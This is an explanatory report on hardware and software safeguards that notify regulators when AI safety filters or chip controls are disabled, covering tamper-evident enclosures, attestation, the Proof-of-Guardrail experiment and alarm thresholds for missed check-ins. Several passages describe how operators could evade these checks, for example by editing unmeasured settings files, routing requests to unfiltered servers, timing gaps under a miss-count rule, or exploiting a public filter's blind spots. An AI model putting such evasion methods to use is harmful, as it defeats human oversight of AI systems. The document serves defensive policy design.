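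The secure enclosure protects what is inside it from physical interference. It might surround one chip, a circuit board or a rack of servers. A small enclosure leaves less for an attacker to get into, while a large one would make repairs awkward, since a technician replacing a failed fan might have to break the seal.

As described, flexHEG gives the certificate to the device's owner, who may show it to others "if they choose to", so it is not yet a self-reporting safeguard. A regulator would have to require certificates at fixed intervals and treat a missing one as a lapse.

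#### Verification and enforcement

For Petrie and Aarne, how strong the enclosure must be depends on the purpose. They argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what an operator has already done, because it discourages operators who want to avoid being caught. Old-fashioned seals may be imperfect, but it would be difficult to defeat them unnoticed on a large share of the chips in a data centre.

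Enforcement requires more than detecting tampering, because it must guarantee what the operator will do in the future. An operator that no longer minds being caught can break the seal openly, as North Korea did when it cut the IAEA's seals, and keep using the chips. To prevent this, the enclosure must automatically and permanently disable the chip before the operator can reach the keys or the checking logic.

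A self-reporting safeguard only has to send a notice, so on this argument it needs only tamper evidence, the weaker kind of protection. As a hypothetical example, if an operator tampers with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random with seals so poor that they recognise tampering only half the time, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one case. If the operator tampers with only ten chips, that chance falls to 1.5%. Tamper evidence can therefore protect against large-scale cheating, which is what matters for training the biggest models, but it is weak against someone who needs only a few chips.

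The calculation also assumes that each seal has an independent chance of exposing the operator. Johnston's results cast doubt on this, because once an attacker has perfected a method, it tends to work on every seal of that kind. At Johnston's median time of 43 seconds per seal, one person could defeat 1,000 seals in about 12 hours. A chip enclosure should be far harder to open than a commercial seal, and cameras would help. But the argument from scale still depends on no one finding a repeatable method that leaves no trace, and testers would need to try hard to find one before anyone relied on that argument.

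Petrie and Aarne describe a way to avoid the delay before an inspector arrives, using a design they place between tamper-evident and tamper-responsive. The enclosure contains a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a structure whose tiny random variations produce a secret key when the device measures them. Opening the enclosure disturbs the structure, so the measurements no longer produce the key the device needs to sign valid certificates. This resembles Johnston's anti-evidence seal. The chip might keep working, but its next check-in would fail, and the recipient would know of the tampering without sending anyone.

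#### How close such enclosures are

Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although someone did break an older IBM device. It is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a government, and their makers disclose little about how the protections work. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out much more heat without giving an attacker a way in.

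Time is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that building it into all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. Even if chipmakers had started when the proposal came out in April 2025, the built-in version could not have replaced unprotected chips before about the end of 2028. Parts added to existing chips could arrive sooner but may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

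### Attestation step by step

Seals and enclosures don't reveal a change made through a software update. The company in the running example could leave every server case closed and still load a filter that blocks almost nothing. To detect this, the regulator needs to know exactly which program is running.

Attestation relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, while any alteration, even to one character, produces a completely different one. In practice nobody can construct a second program with the same fingerprint as the first. Attestation also needs a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code from the machine's owner and can sign statements about it. For a filter, the process would go roughly as follows:

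1. The company registers the filter's code with the regulator, who calculates its fingerprint and publishes the value.
2. When the company's server loads the filter into the trusted execution environment, the hardware calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the challenge together, using a secret key that the company cannot read.
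5. The regulator checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the challenge is the one it sent and that the fingerprint matches the published value.

Without the challenge, the company could record a valid message on Monday, replace the filter on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's message. The signature stops the company from forging a message. The regulator checks the signature using a certificate from the chip maker or the cloud provider.

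Suppose one line of the registered filter blocks any request with a danger score of 0.80 or more, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.99. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Line in the loaded filter | Fingerprint the hardware signs | Published value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if score is at least 0.80 | 7c1e a94b | 7c1e a94b | Match |
| Block if score is at least 0.99 | e03f 51d2 | 7c1e a94b | No match |

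The regulator would see a mismatch even if only one line of the program had changed, but it would not see which line, or whether the filter had become looser or stricter. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment could also break the match. If every mismatch counted as a disabling event, the definition would again be too broad, so the company should register each new version before using it, and the regulator should repeat its test of the filter on that version. A mismatch would then mean that the company was running something it had not registered.

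The fingerprint covers only what the hardware measures. If the filter reads its threshold or a list of exempt customers from a separate settings file after it starts, the company can alter that file without changing the fingerprint. The settings therefore have to be part of the measured program. Petrie and Aarne describe a commercial approach that also signs a record of whatever code and data a machine loads later, which an auditor can check against detailed logs.

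### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the signing key staying secret. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated attestation hardware in commercial use.

Petrie and Aarne judge that software checks backed by trusted execution environments are probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. When they wrote, Nvidia did not claim that its version for AI chips could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes discover serious flaws that attackers can exploit without physical access. Petrie and Aarne still think this level of security may be enough for regulation within one country, where a company would have trouble hiding a major effort to break the hardware because any of its engineers doing the work might disclose it. It is much less reassuring for chips in a country whose government wants the safeguard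 to fail. Attestation there would need to be combined with an enclosure around the hardware, and perhaps with other evidence, such as power readings, to compare with its results.

### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that uses attestation to prove that an AI agent uses a safety filter. Without such proof, a person who talks to someone else's agent online has only the developer's word for this. The system keeps the developer's instructions to the agent private.

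The researchers built it around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on services such as Telegram. The agent ran in Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment, inside a public program that filtered its inputs and outputs. The hardware measured this program before the developer's private agent loaded. The researchers tried two filters: Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches. The hardware signed a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply rather than a separate random challenge, so each proof was tied to one exchange.

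They then simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the filter code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The check caught every change. This result is expected from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the researchers built the system correctly. They did not simulate any attacks on the hardware.

The protection slowed the filters and the agent's replies by 25% to 38%, with an average of about 34%. Producing the signed statement took a further tenth of a second, and checking it took about five thousandths of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the basic one that could otherwise have run the agent, because the whole protected program has to fit in memory. Over a year, that is roughly $1,700 instead of $90, which might put off a hobbyist but would hardly matter to a large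 AI company. The ratio may be quite different for a company that already runs its models on expensive machines.

Two features of the set-up would need to change before a regulator could rely on it. First, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the protected program contacted over the internet, so the proof covered only the code that called the filter and handled its result. Users had to decide for themselves whether to trust the service. Second, Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. This is reasonable when the developer is a small firm renting a server, because Amazon is then an outsider, but it would not be if Amazon were the operator. A company that runs its own data centres would need hardware whose keys even its own engineers could not reach.

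A user who receives a reply can demand proof that it was filtered, but a regulator receiving hourly attestations learns only that a genuine filter is running on some server. The company could still send its largest customer's requests to another server with no filter. The regulator could partly remedy this by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and asking for proof that the replies they receive were filtered. That would catch a company that had stopped filtering for everyone, but perhaps not one that had exempted a single customer.

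### Proof that the filter works

Attestation can confirm that a particular filter ran but not that it works well, and the filter in this experiment did not. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56. A filter this weak would fall far below the 95% floor in the sample definition, yet every attestation would still come back valid.

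The method could even make matters worse, since the filter's code has to be public for users to check its fingerprint. A dishonest developer can study the code, find requests or wording that the filter misses, and build an agent that uses them. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to bypass the filter, so they suggest letting the developer add only written instructions, which the machine cannot execute as code. They also warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

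Their remedy is for users to insist on filters that the research community regards as best practice. A regulator could go further and use a secret test, as the sample definition requires. It could also inspect the filter's code privately and register the fingerprint without publishing the filter. This would make the filter's weaknesses harder for outsiders to find, although the company would still know them.

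Hardware can also attest to the test itself. Jin and colleagues cite "attestable audits", a 2025 proposal by Schnabl and colleagues that lets users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a security audit. For the hosted filter, the regulator could load its secret test requests into a trusted execution environment along with the filter and the model. The hardware would sign the score together with the fingerprints of the filter and model, and the company would never see the requests. Later attestations would show whether the company was still running the same filter and model that had passed.

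Jin and colleagues say one advantage of their system is that developers can adopt a well-tested filter without repeating a full audit. This is probably an advantage for a small developer, but a regulator would still want a new audit whenever a developer changed the model behind the filter.

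## Setting the alarm: missing signals, thresholds and false alarms

Once a safeguard has a sensor, the designer has to decide how much signal loss should trigger a notice. Chips and servers stop sending signals every day for ordinary reasons, so a strict rule causes many false alarms (notices sent when no reportable disabling took place), while a lenient one gives an operator days to act unobserved.

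### Why silence is harder to hide than an alarm

An operator can silence an alarm by blocking a single message, but blocking a scheduled check-in leaves a gap that the outside party can notice. The operator can't fill that gap by resending an earlier check-in, because each one has to answer a new challenge.

A missing signal doesn't reveal its cause. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines servers at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, where GPUs sometimes lose their connection to the rest of the server, or "fall off the bus". In the five incidents with complete records, the temperature and power readings gave little or no warning before some or all of the GPU readings disappeared. A chip that had erased its signing key after someone opened its case would look much the same from outside.

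### How many missed check-ins to allow

Suppose 100,000 exported chips each check in once a day, and each has a 1% chance of missing a check-in for an innocent reason. If one miss triggers a notice, the recipient gets about 1,000 false alarms a day. If misses are independent, requiring several in a row quickly reduces false alarms because the probabilities multiply.

| Misses in a row before a notice | Chance per chip per day | False alarms from 100,000 chips | Longest delay |
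|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 a day | 1 day |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 a day | 2 days |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 every 10 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 every 1,000 days | 4 days |

Waiting for three misses seems like a good compromise, but the delay matters more for some controls than for others. Three days is long enough to fly a chip to another continent, but the notice is still useful then because the chip is still missing. An operator who wants to run a model without its safety filter might need only an afternoon, and could finish before the notice arrived. The filter in the running example therefore checks in every hour, so the longest delay under a three-miss rule is three hours.

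An operator who knows about the three-miss rule can evade it by disabling a control for two check-ins, restoring it for the third, and repeating this indefinitely. A second limit, such as a notice for any chip that misses five check-ins in a 30-day month, prevents this. On the same assumptions, it would add only about one false alarm a month across all 100,000 chips.

### When misses are connected

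The table assumes that misses are independent, but a chip that is broken today will probably still be broken tomorrow. Suppose that 1% of chips still miss their check-in on any given day, but that a chip that misses one has a 50% chance of missing the next. About 500 chips then newly go silent each day, of which 250 miss a second check-in and 125 miss a third. The three-miss rule now produces 125 false alarms a day instead of one every ten days.

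This also limits how much an operator can gain from frequent check-ins. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google takes a faulty machine offline, runs tests that last many hours, and repeats them after each attempted repair. With hourly check-ins, one repair would easily exceed a three-miss threshold.

One fault can also disable several chips. Wen and colleagues note that one failed component stops the whole machine, which may hold eight GPUs. The network switch that serves a rack of machines is another shared point of failure, but it rarely fails. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where about one such switch in 2,000 has a critical error or crashes each month.

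Outages of a whole site are rarer still but much larger. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. It had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Networks caused three, file systems two and maintenance two, and one followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply. If the 100,000 exported chips sat in five data centres of 20,000 each, a three-day outage at one of them would produce 20,000 notices at once. If false alarms were independent, as the table assumes, that many would take about 550 years to accumulate.

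The obvious remedy is to combine missed signals from chips that share a server, switch or site into one notice. However, an operator could stage a power cut as cover for opening some of the machines or moving the whole data centre. The combined notice should therefore list every chip involved, and each chip should pass a new check when the power returns. Any chip that does not respond should then get its own notice. The local power company or network provider can also confirm whether there was an outage.

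### How many notices are real

Even a rule with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Bayes' rule shows how the base rate, the proportion of chips that someone tampers with, affects the probability that a notice reflects real tampering.

Suppose that operators tamper with 50 of the 100,000 chips in a year and the safeguard catches 95% of these. Another 2,000 chips stop checking in permanently because they have failed. For a chip that triggers a notice, the probability of tampering is:

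(0.95 × 0.0005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.02) ≈ 0.023

On average, about 47.5 of every 2,047.5 notices would be genuine, or 2.3%, so the recipient would have to investigate about 43 notices to find one case of tampering. Making the sensor more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 50 tampered chips instead of 95% of them, the share of genuine notices would rise only to 2.4%.

A second check helps far more. If it clears 95% of the innocent lapses and none of the tampered chips, 100 false alarms and 47.5 real ones remain, so about 32% of the notices are real. That is a reasonable basis for sending an inspector, whereas 2% probably isn't.

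### What GPU failure records imply

The assumption of 2,000 permanent failures means that 2% of chips die each year. Published records vary widely, partly because they count different things.

The best long-run data on GPU failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran older Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs over nearly seven years. The first failure was a lost connection to the host computer ("falling off the bus") for 1,127 of them and a serious memory error for 3,093. Together, these failures affected about 3% of the GPUs a year, although a memory error doesn't always put a chip permanently out of use. Cooling also affects survival. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled positions survived three years. He also traces the popular claim that AI chips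 last "three years at most" to an anonymous source quoted in a social media post.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a smaller record, describes a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia GPUs in which few faults were permanent. Only eight of the 58 incidents needed a replacement part, and in seven of those the part was a processor or network card, so the same GPU could return to service after 57 of the incidents. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many faults needing repair by the vendor.

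The next table repeats the calculation with these rates, still assuming 50 tampered chips a year.

| Source of the rate | Innocent lapses a year among 100,000 chips | Notices that are real | After the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DumpsterCluster*, GPUs only | 800 | 5.6% | 54% |
| Assumption above | 2,000 | 2.3% | 32% |
| Titan, from *SSH-Net* | 3,100 | 1.5% | 23% |
| *DumpsterCluster*, all replaced parts | 6,250 | 0.8% | 13% |
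| IBM's lower rate, from *ReviveMoE* | 24,000 | 0.2% | 4% |

The 2% assumption therefore seems reasonable for chips that die, but far too low if the recipient counts every fault, because temporary faults are very common. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a training run of that size at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. Their records from a smaller run show 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which would mean around 10,000 a year for 100,000 GPUs with eight in each server. Many of these interruptions have nothing to do with a dying chip. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 46% of fault tickets to software and 13% to the building or its environment, based on more than 1,000 GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance. If every interruption produced a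 notice, fewer than one notice in 200 would be real.

The assumption that 1% of daily check-ins fail also looks plausible for an established site. Cui and colleagues found that GPU servers on Delta were available 99.5% of the time, so about 0.5% of check-ins at random times would fail even without network faults. New clusters are less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a new cluster, the longest a large training job ran without failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours by July. A recipient should probably expect more missed check-ins in the first months and set the threshold accordingly.

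Failure records also leave out working chips that owners retire. If owners replaced all 100,000 chips over six years, an average of nearly 17,000 a year would stop checking in, over eight times the assumed number of failures. Owners should therefore have to announce retirements in advance and account for where each chip goes, especially since retired chips are obvious candidates for smuggling.

### How power plants fill in missing data

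US power plants have dealt with missing signals for decades. Large plants must measure their sulphur dioxide continuously and hold an allowance for every ton they emit. A plant could save money if hours with a broken monitor counted as zero, so Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations requires the plant to fill each gap with an estimate. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* makes the estimate less favourable to the plant as the gap gets longer and the monitor's record gets worse.

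| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
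| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

In an invented example, a plant measures 200 parts per million just before and after a ten-hour gap in its data. Over the previous 720 hours, its 95th percentile was 350 and its maximum was 500, and it could emit up to 2,000. If the plant's monitoring record is good, it fills the gap with 200. With 92% of its data valid it must use 350, with 85% it must use 500, and with 75% it must use 2,000. An unreliable monitor therefore costs the plant money, and nobody has to prove that the plant was hiding anything.

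The rules also let a plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide use a lower estimate in the bottom two tiers if it provides other evidence that the equipment was working during the gap. An AI operator could similarly be treated more leniently if independent power readings or logs showed that its chips were idle or its filter was running while the check-ins were missing.

This approach works for quantities. If a licence limited how much computation a group of chips could do, the recipient could count every hour without a signal as an hour at full power. A filter is either running or not, so there is no percentile to substitute. The nearest equivalent is a limit on hours without a signal that falls as an operator's record gets worse.

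The power-plant rules have a weakness too. A plant with a good record can lose its monitor for up to 24 hours and still estimate the missing emissions from the clean hours on either side. Five percent of a year is 438 hours, which is enough to hide a few hours of high emissions. An AI operator could likewise time the gaps in its signal for when they were most useful, so a recipient should look at when the gaps occur as well as how long they last.

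### Deliberate gaps in ship tracking

Many ships carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position to avoid collisions. Fisheries researchers also use AIS to look for illegal fishing, but a crew that wants to hide can switch the transponder off. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* that analysts must separate deliberate disabling from signal gaps caused by crowded radio channels or poor equipment.

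Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for deliberate gaps in fishing ships' transmissions worldwide, using data from 2017 to 2019. They first discarded gaps that were shorter than 12 hours, within 50 nautical miles of shore or in areas with poor satellite reception, because they could not judge these with confidence. They classed a remaining gap as deliberate if the ship had been transmitting reliably, with at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap. This gave 55,368 suspected disabling events, which hid up to 6% of fishing activity in the waters they studied.

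On a labelled test set, the rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of innocent gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. That 86% is far better than the 2% in the chip example, but much of the difference comes from the base rate. The overall accuracy that Welch and colleagues report implies that about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate and that the rule found slightly under half of them. A rule with the same error rates, applied to 50 tampered chips and 2,000 innocent lapses, would flag about 24 of the tampered chips and 74 of the lapses, so only about a quarter of its notices would be about real tampering.

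The base rate of deliberate disabling can be lower at sea than in that test set. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity there to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

The rule may not transfer to chips. A strong signal followed by sudden silence suggests that a ship's crew has switched off the transponder, but Bidollahkhani and colleagues found the same pattern when GPUs failed on their own. Where and when the signal stops is probably more useful. Welch and colleagues found that disabling was more common near places where fishing ships may transfer their catch to cargo ships, and just outside other countries' waters. The crew of the Oyang 77 switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught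 the ship fishing illegally. For chips, the equivalent might be several lapses shortly before a data centre changes owners.

Even deliberate gaps in AIS signals can be lawful. Some crews appear to turn AIS off to avoid pirates or to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. American trawlers off Alaska often disable it, but US authorities can still track them through a separate system that competitors can't read and crews can't legally switch off. This is an argument for sending chip check-ins privately to the recipient, so that operators have fewer legitimate reasons to block them.

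### Burglar alarms and ankle tags

Most burglar alarm calls are false. *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, put the share at between 94% and 98%. It estimated that American police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion. An officer answering one of these calls was about as likely to find a real problem as the recipient in the chip example.

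Some cities adopted "verified response", under which police attend only after someone else, such as a private guard, has confirmed signs of a break-in. Salt Lake City introduced this in December 2000, and its police handled about 90% fewer alarm calls. Alarm companies and their customers now had to pay for the checks. Checking also takes time, but the delay matters less when a chip has died in its server than when a burglar may leave within minutes.

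Electronic ankle tags are closer to a self-reporting safeguard, because the wearer has a reason to defeat them. Tags send alerts when someone cuts the strap, but also when a battery runs down or the wearer goes somewhere with poor reception. In March 2013 a parolee in Colorado removed his tag. The system detected the removal and sent a tamper alert, but the alert looked like an equipment fault, so the first response was to arrange a repair appointment, which he missed. Officers took about five days to go to his home. He killed two people that week, including Tom Clements, the head of the state's prisons.

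### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

False alarms can also come from people who would rather report too much than risk a fine. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction might be money laundering. They face fines for failing to report a case but not for reporting an innocent customer. Banks have reported innocent people, including Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

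*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models the consequences. A bank monitors a transaction and gets an imperfect signal that the transaction is either suspicious or ordinary. The bank then decides whether to file a report, and filing has a cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank.

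The bank will report even an ordinary-looking transaction when:

chance it is laundering × chance the government finds out × fine > cost of a report

Suppose 2% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a suspicious signal then has a 15.5% chance of being laundering, and one with an ordinary signal has about a 0.23% chance. Suppose also that a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. A fine of about $6,500 makes it worthwhile to report a suspicious transaction, though the fine has to be somewhat higher to make the bank pay for monitoring. Above about $442,000, the bank is better off reporting ordinary transactions too, so it reports everything and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

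In the model, prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and later fall back to where they started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the banks are still paying for monitoring and reports. Takáts also concludes that the fine should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government then investigates harder, which raises the bank's risk of getting caught.

His evidence from the United States fits the model but doesn't prove it. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the agency that collects the reports warned that banks were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But much else changed after the attacks of September 2001,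 and prosecutions depend on more than the quality of reports.

Later evidence from Italy partly contradicts this. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), Gara, Manaresi and colleagues compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure to report apparently doesn't always make reports useless, perhaps because inspectors can look at how a bank makes its decisions, while fines punish only the cases the bank missed.

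The model applies wherever a person, rather than a device, decides whether to pass something on. An exporter who learns that a chip has missed its check-in, for example, might worry about a fine. If the law punished exporters for failing to forward a real diversion but never for forwarding a lapse caused by a broken chip, their safest policy would be to forward all 2,000 lapses and leave the government to work out which were diversions. An engineer who sets the alarm threshold and expects blame only for missed tampering has the same incentive to over-report.

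### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy for false alarms is a repair window, in which the recipient records a lapse immediately but waits a fixed time before treating it as a reportable event. In one incident on Delta, clearing a faulty server's jobs and restarting it took 23 hours, so a window of two or three days would cover many ordinary repairs. Longer repairs could qualify for an extension if the operator registered them with the recipient. *DumpsterCluster* suggests that the original chip would check in again after nearly all faults.

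The Colorado case shows the risk of waiting. A chip that returns after a repair should have to pass a new check of its location and condition, and the silence allowed before an alarm should be shorter for chips whose loss would matter more. Each chip could also have an annual limit on silent time. A limit of one percent of the year, about 88 hours, would allow several short repairs but prevent an operator from repeatedly using the allowed silence as cover.

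Staged confirmation adds the second check from the earlier calculation. The recipient might first query the chip again by another route, then ask the operator for logs or the failed part, and send an inspector only if neither step resolves the notice. With 2,000 innocent lapses a year, the recipient would need to resolve five or six notices a day but make fewer than three visits a week. About one visit in three would find tampering, compared with one in 43 without the second check.

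These figures assume that the second check never clears a tampered chip. That is optimistic if the operator supplies the evidence, since an operator who has tampered with a chip will probably have an explanation ready. If the check cleared half of the tampered chips, only 19% of the remaining notices would be real, and the safeguard would catch 47.5% of tampering instead of 95%. The recipient should therefore ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the dead chip, which the manufacturer could examine and match to its records.

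Fees give operators a reason to prevent false alarms. An operator could have a free allowance based on normal failure rates and pay a fee for each innocent lapse beyond it, an arrangement many American cities use for burglar alarms. Faults are often concentrated enough for this to work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined a cluster of 63 servers in which three accounted for more than half of the occasions when a server was kept out of a training job. An operator that had to pay for repeated lapses would soon repair or replace such machines. This would also make it harder to pass off deliberate disabling as a fault, since another lapse from a server with a long history of faults is unlikely to raise suspicion.

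Takáts proposes a different fee, which the bank would pay for every report it files and the government could return to the industry as a whole. This would discourage defensive reporting, but charging an exporter for each notice might also discourage it from forwarding a real one. He also suggests a "safe harbour" that would exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period. For chips, it would probably be better to charge the operator for unreliable equipment and give the exporter a safe harbour if it follows the agreed checks before forwarding a notice. The fee has to stay modest, because a large one would punish operators for being in places with poor power or internet connections, where innocent lapses will be more common.

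## Deciding who is told, how fast and what

A lapse that crosses the alarm threshold produces a notice, and the designer has to decide where it goes. Everyone who handles the notice on the way can delay it, soften it or lose it. But a notice that goes straight to a regulator arrives before anyone has checked whether the chip has simply failed.

### Four routes for a notice

| Route | Existing example | Who could hold a notice back | Main drawback |
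|---|---|---|---|
| Device to authority | Smart tachographs in European lorries | Nobody, once the device has sent it | The authority has to do all the sorting |
| Device to vendor to authority | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, if Nvidia had to pass lapses on | The vendor | The vendor reports on its own customers |
| Operator to authority | Current AI incident laws | The operator | The operator must notice the event and be honest about it |
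| Public log | Certificate Transparency | Nobody, once the entry is in the log | Attackers can read it too |

The shortest route is to send reports directly to the regulator. In the hosted-filter example, the company's server sends its hourly messages to the regulator's server, so the regulator learns of a lapse as soon as the company does. With this arrangement, the regulator needs a server that never goes down and staff who can tell a failed chip from a stolen one.

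A vendor is better at diagnosing lapses, since a company like Nvidia has the serial numbers, repair records and engineers. But it would be informing on customers who spend billions of dollars with it, and a vendor that reported every suspicious lapse might lose sales to one that didn't. The law can oblige exporters to pass on what they learn, but a simpler protection is to send each signed message to the vendor and the authority at the same time. The vendor can still do the diagnosis, and the authority already has the original message and can ask how the vendor handled it.

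Having the operator report takes the least work, and it is the only route that can explain why something happened. It isn't a self-reporting safeguard by itself, because the operator decides whether to send the report.

Public logs have worked well in web security. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, and a company that issues a certificate for google.com to the wrong person lets that person impersonate Google. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, issuers record their certificates in logs that anyone can read. Fingerprints link each entry to the earlier ones, so outsiders can tell if whoever keeps the log deletes an entry. In September 2015, without a regulator's involvement, Google found in these logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by the security company Symantec, as Google described in *Improved Digital Certificate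 Security* (2015).

A similar log for AI filters would let researchers, customers and journalists watch for lapses. It would also show anyone looking for help with a pathogen which services currently had no filter. The regulator could avoid this by posting only a fingerprint of each hour's record, then publishing the records themselves after the operator has restored the filter. If the regulator posts a fingerprint every hour, even when there has been no notice, and adds a random number to each record before computing its fingerprint, outsiders can't tell which hours contained a notice. If anyone later alters or removes a notice, the published record won't match its fingerprint.

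For a hosted filter, the direct route is probably best, with a copy to the operator and a delayed public log. The vendor's help is more valuable for chips because they produce many more innocent lapses.

### The smart tachograph

European lorries already use the direct route. A tachograph records a driver's driving and rest times. Hauliers and drivers have a reason to tamper with it, because legal limits on driving time restrict how much they can deliver. "Smart" tachographs, compulsory in newly registered vehicles since June 2019, can transmit signs of tampering to inspectors by short-range radio while the lorry is moving. The inspector then decides whether to stop the lorry.

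The 2019 version sends 19 items and the 2023 version sends 25, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), which transport organisations and consultants prepared for the European Commission. Many are yes-or-no answers about the previous ten days, such as whether someone drove without a valid card or whether the motion data contained errors. Others include the number of power interruptions, the time of the latest attempted security breach and the dates of the last two calibrations. The 2023 version adds driving times. It also sends the time of the last authenticated satellite position, but not the position itself.

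The law restricts what inspectors may do with this information. Article 9 of the tachograph regulation, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), contains these rules:

- The tachograph transmits only when an authority's equipment requests it.
- Authorities may use the data only to check compliance with the tachograph regulation.
- They must delete the data within three hours unless it indicates possible tampering, and must also delete it if the roadside check doesn't confirm the tampering.
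- The transmission can never lead to an automatic fine or penalty.
- Transport companies must tell their drivers that remote checks are possible.

CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS call the system a "preselection tool". A power interruption might mean someone disconnected the tachograph to hide a few hours of driving, or a mechanic changed the battery. The inspector has to look at the vehicle to find out which. Inspectors can still stop lorries at random, so a clean signal doesn't exempt anyone from a check.

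AI designers could copy most of these rules, but not the one that keeps the device silent until an inspector asks. Under that rule, a lorry that never passes a reader never reports anything. That may be tolerable for lorries, which use public roads every day, but a data centre is a closed site, so it has to send its check-ins unprompted.

The tachograph also shows that a direct route needs a recipient with the right equipment. Inspectors need a reader and a control card that decrypts the data, and national authorities had until August 2024 to equip themselves. Trans.iNFO's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* found that the Hungarian police had no readers and that Lithuania's inspectors were still waiting for theirs, so neither could receive data from the transmitters that lorries there were carrying.

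### What AI companies must report by law

Current AI reporting laws all use the operator route. Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027.

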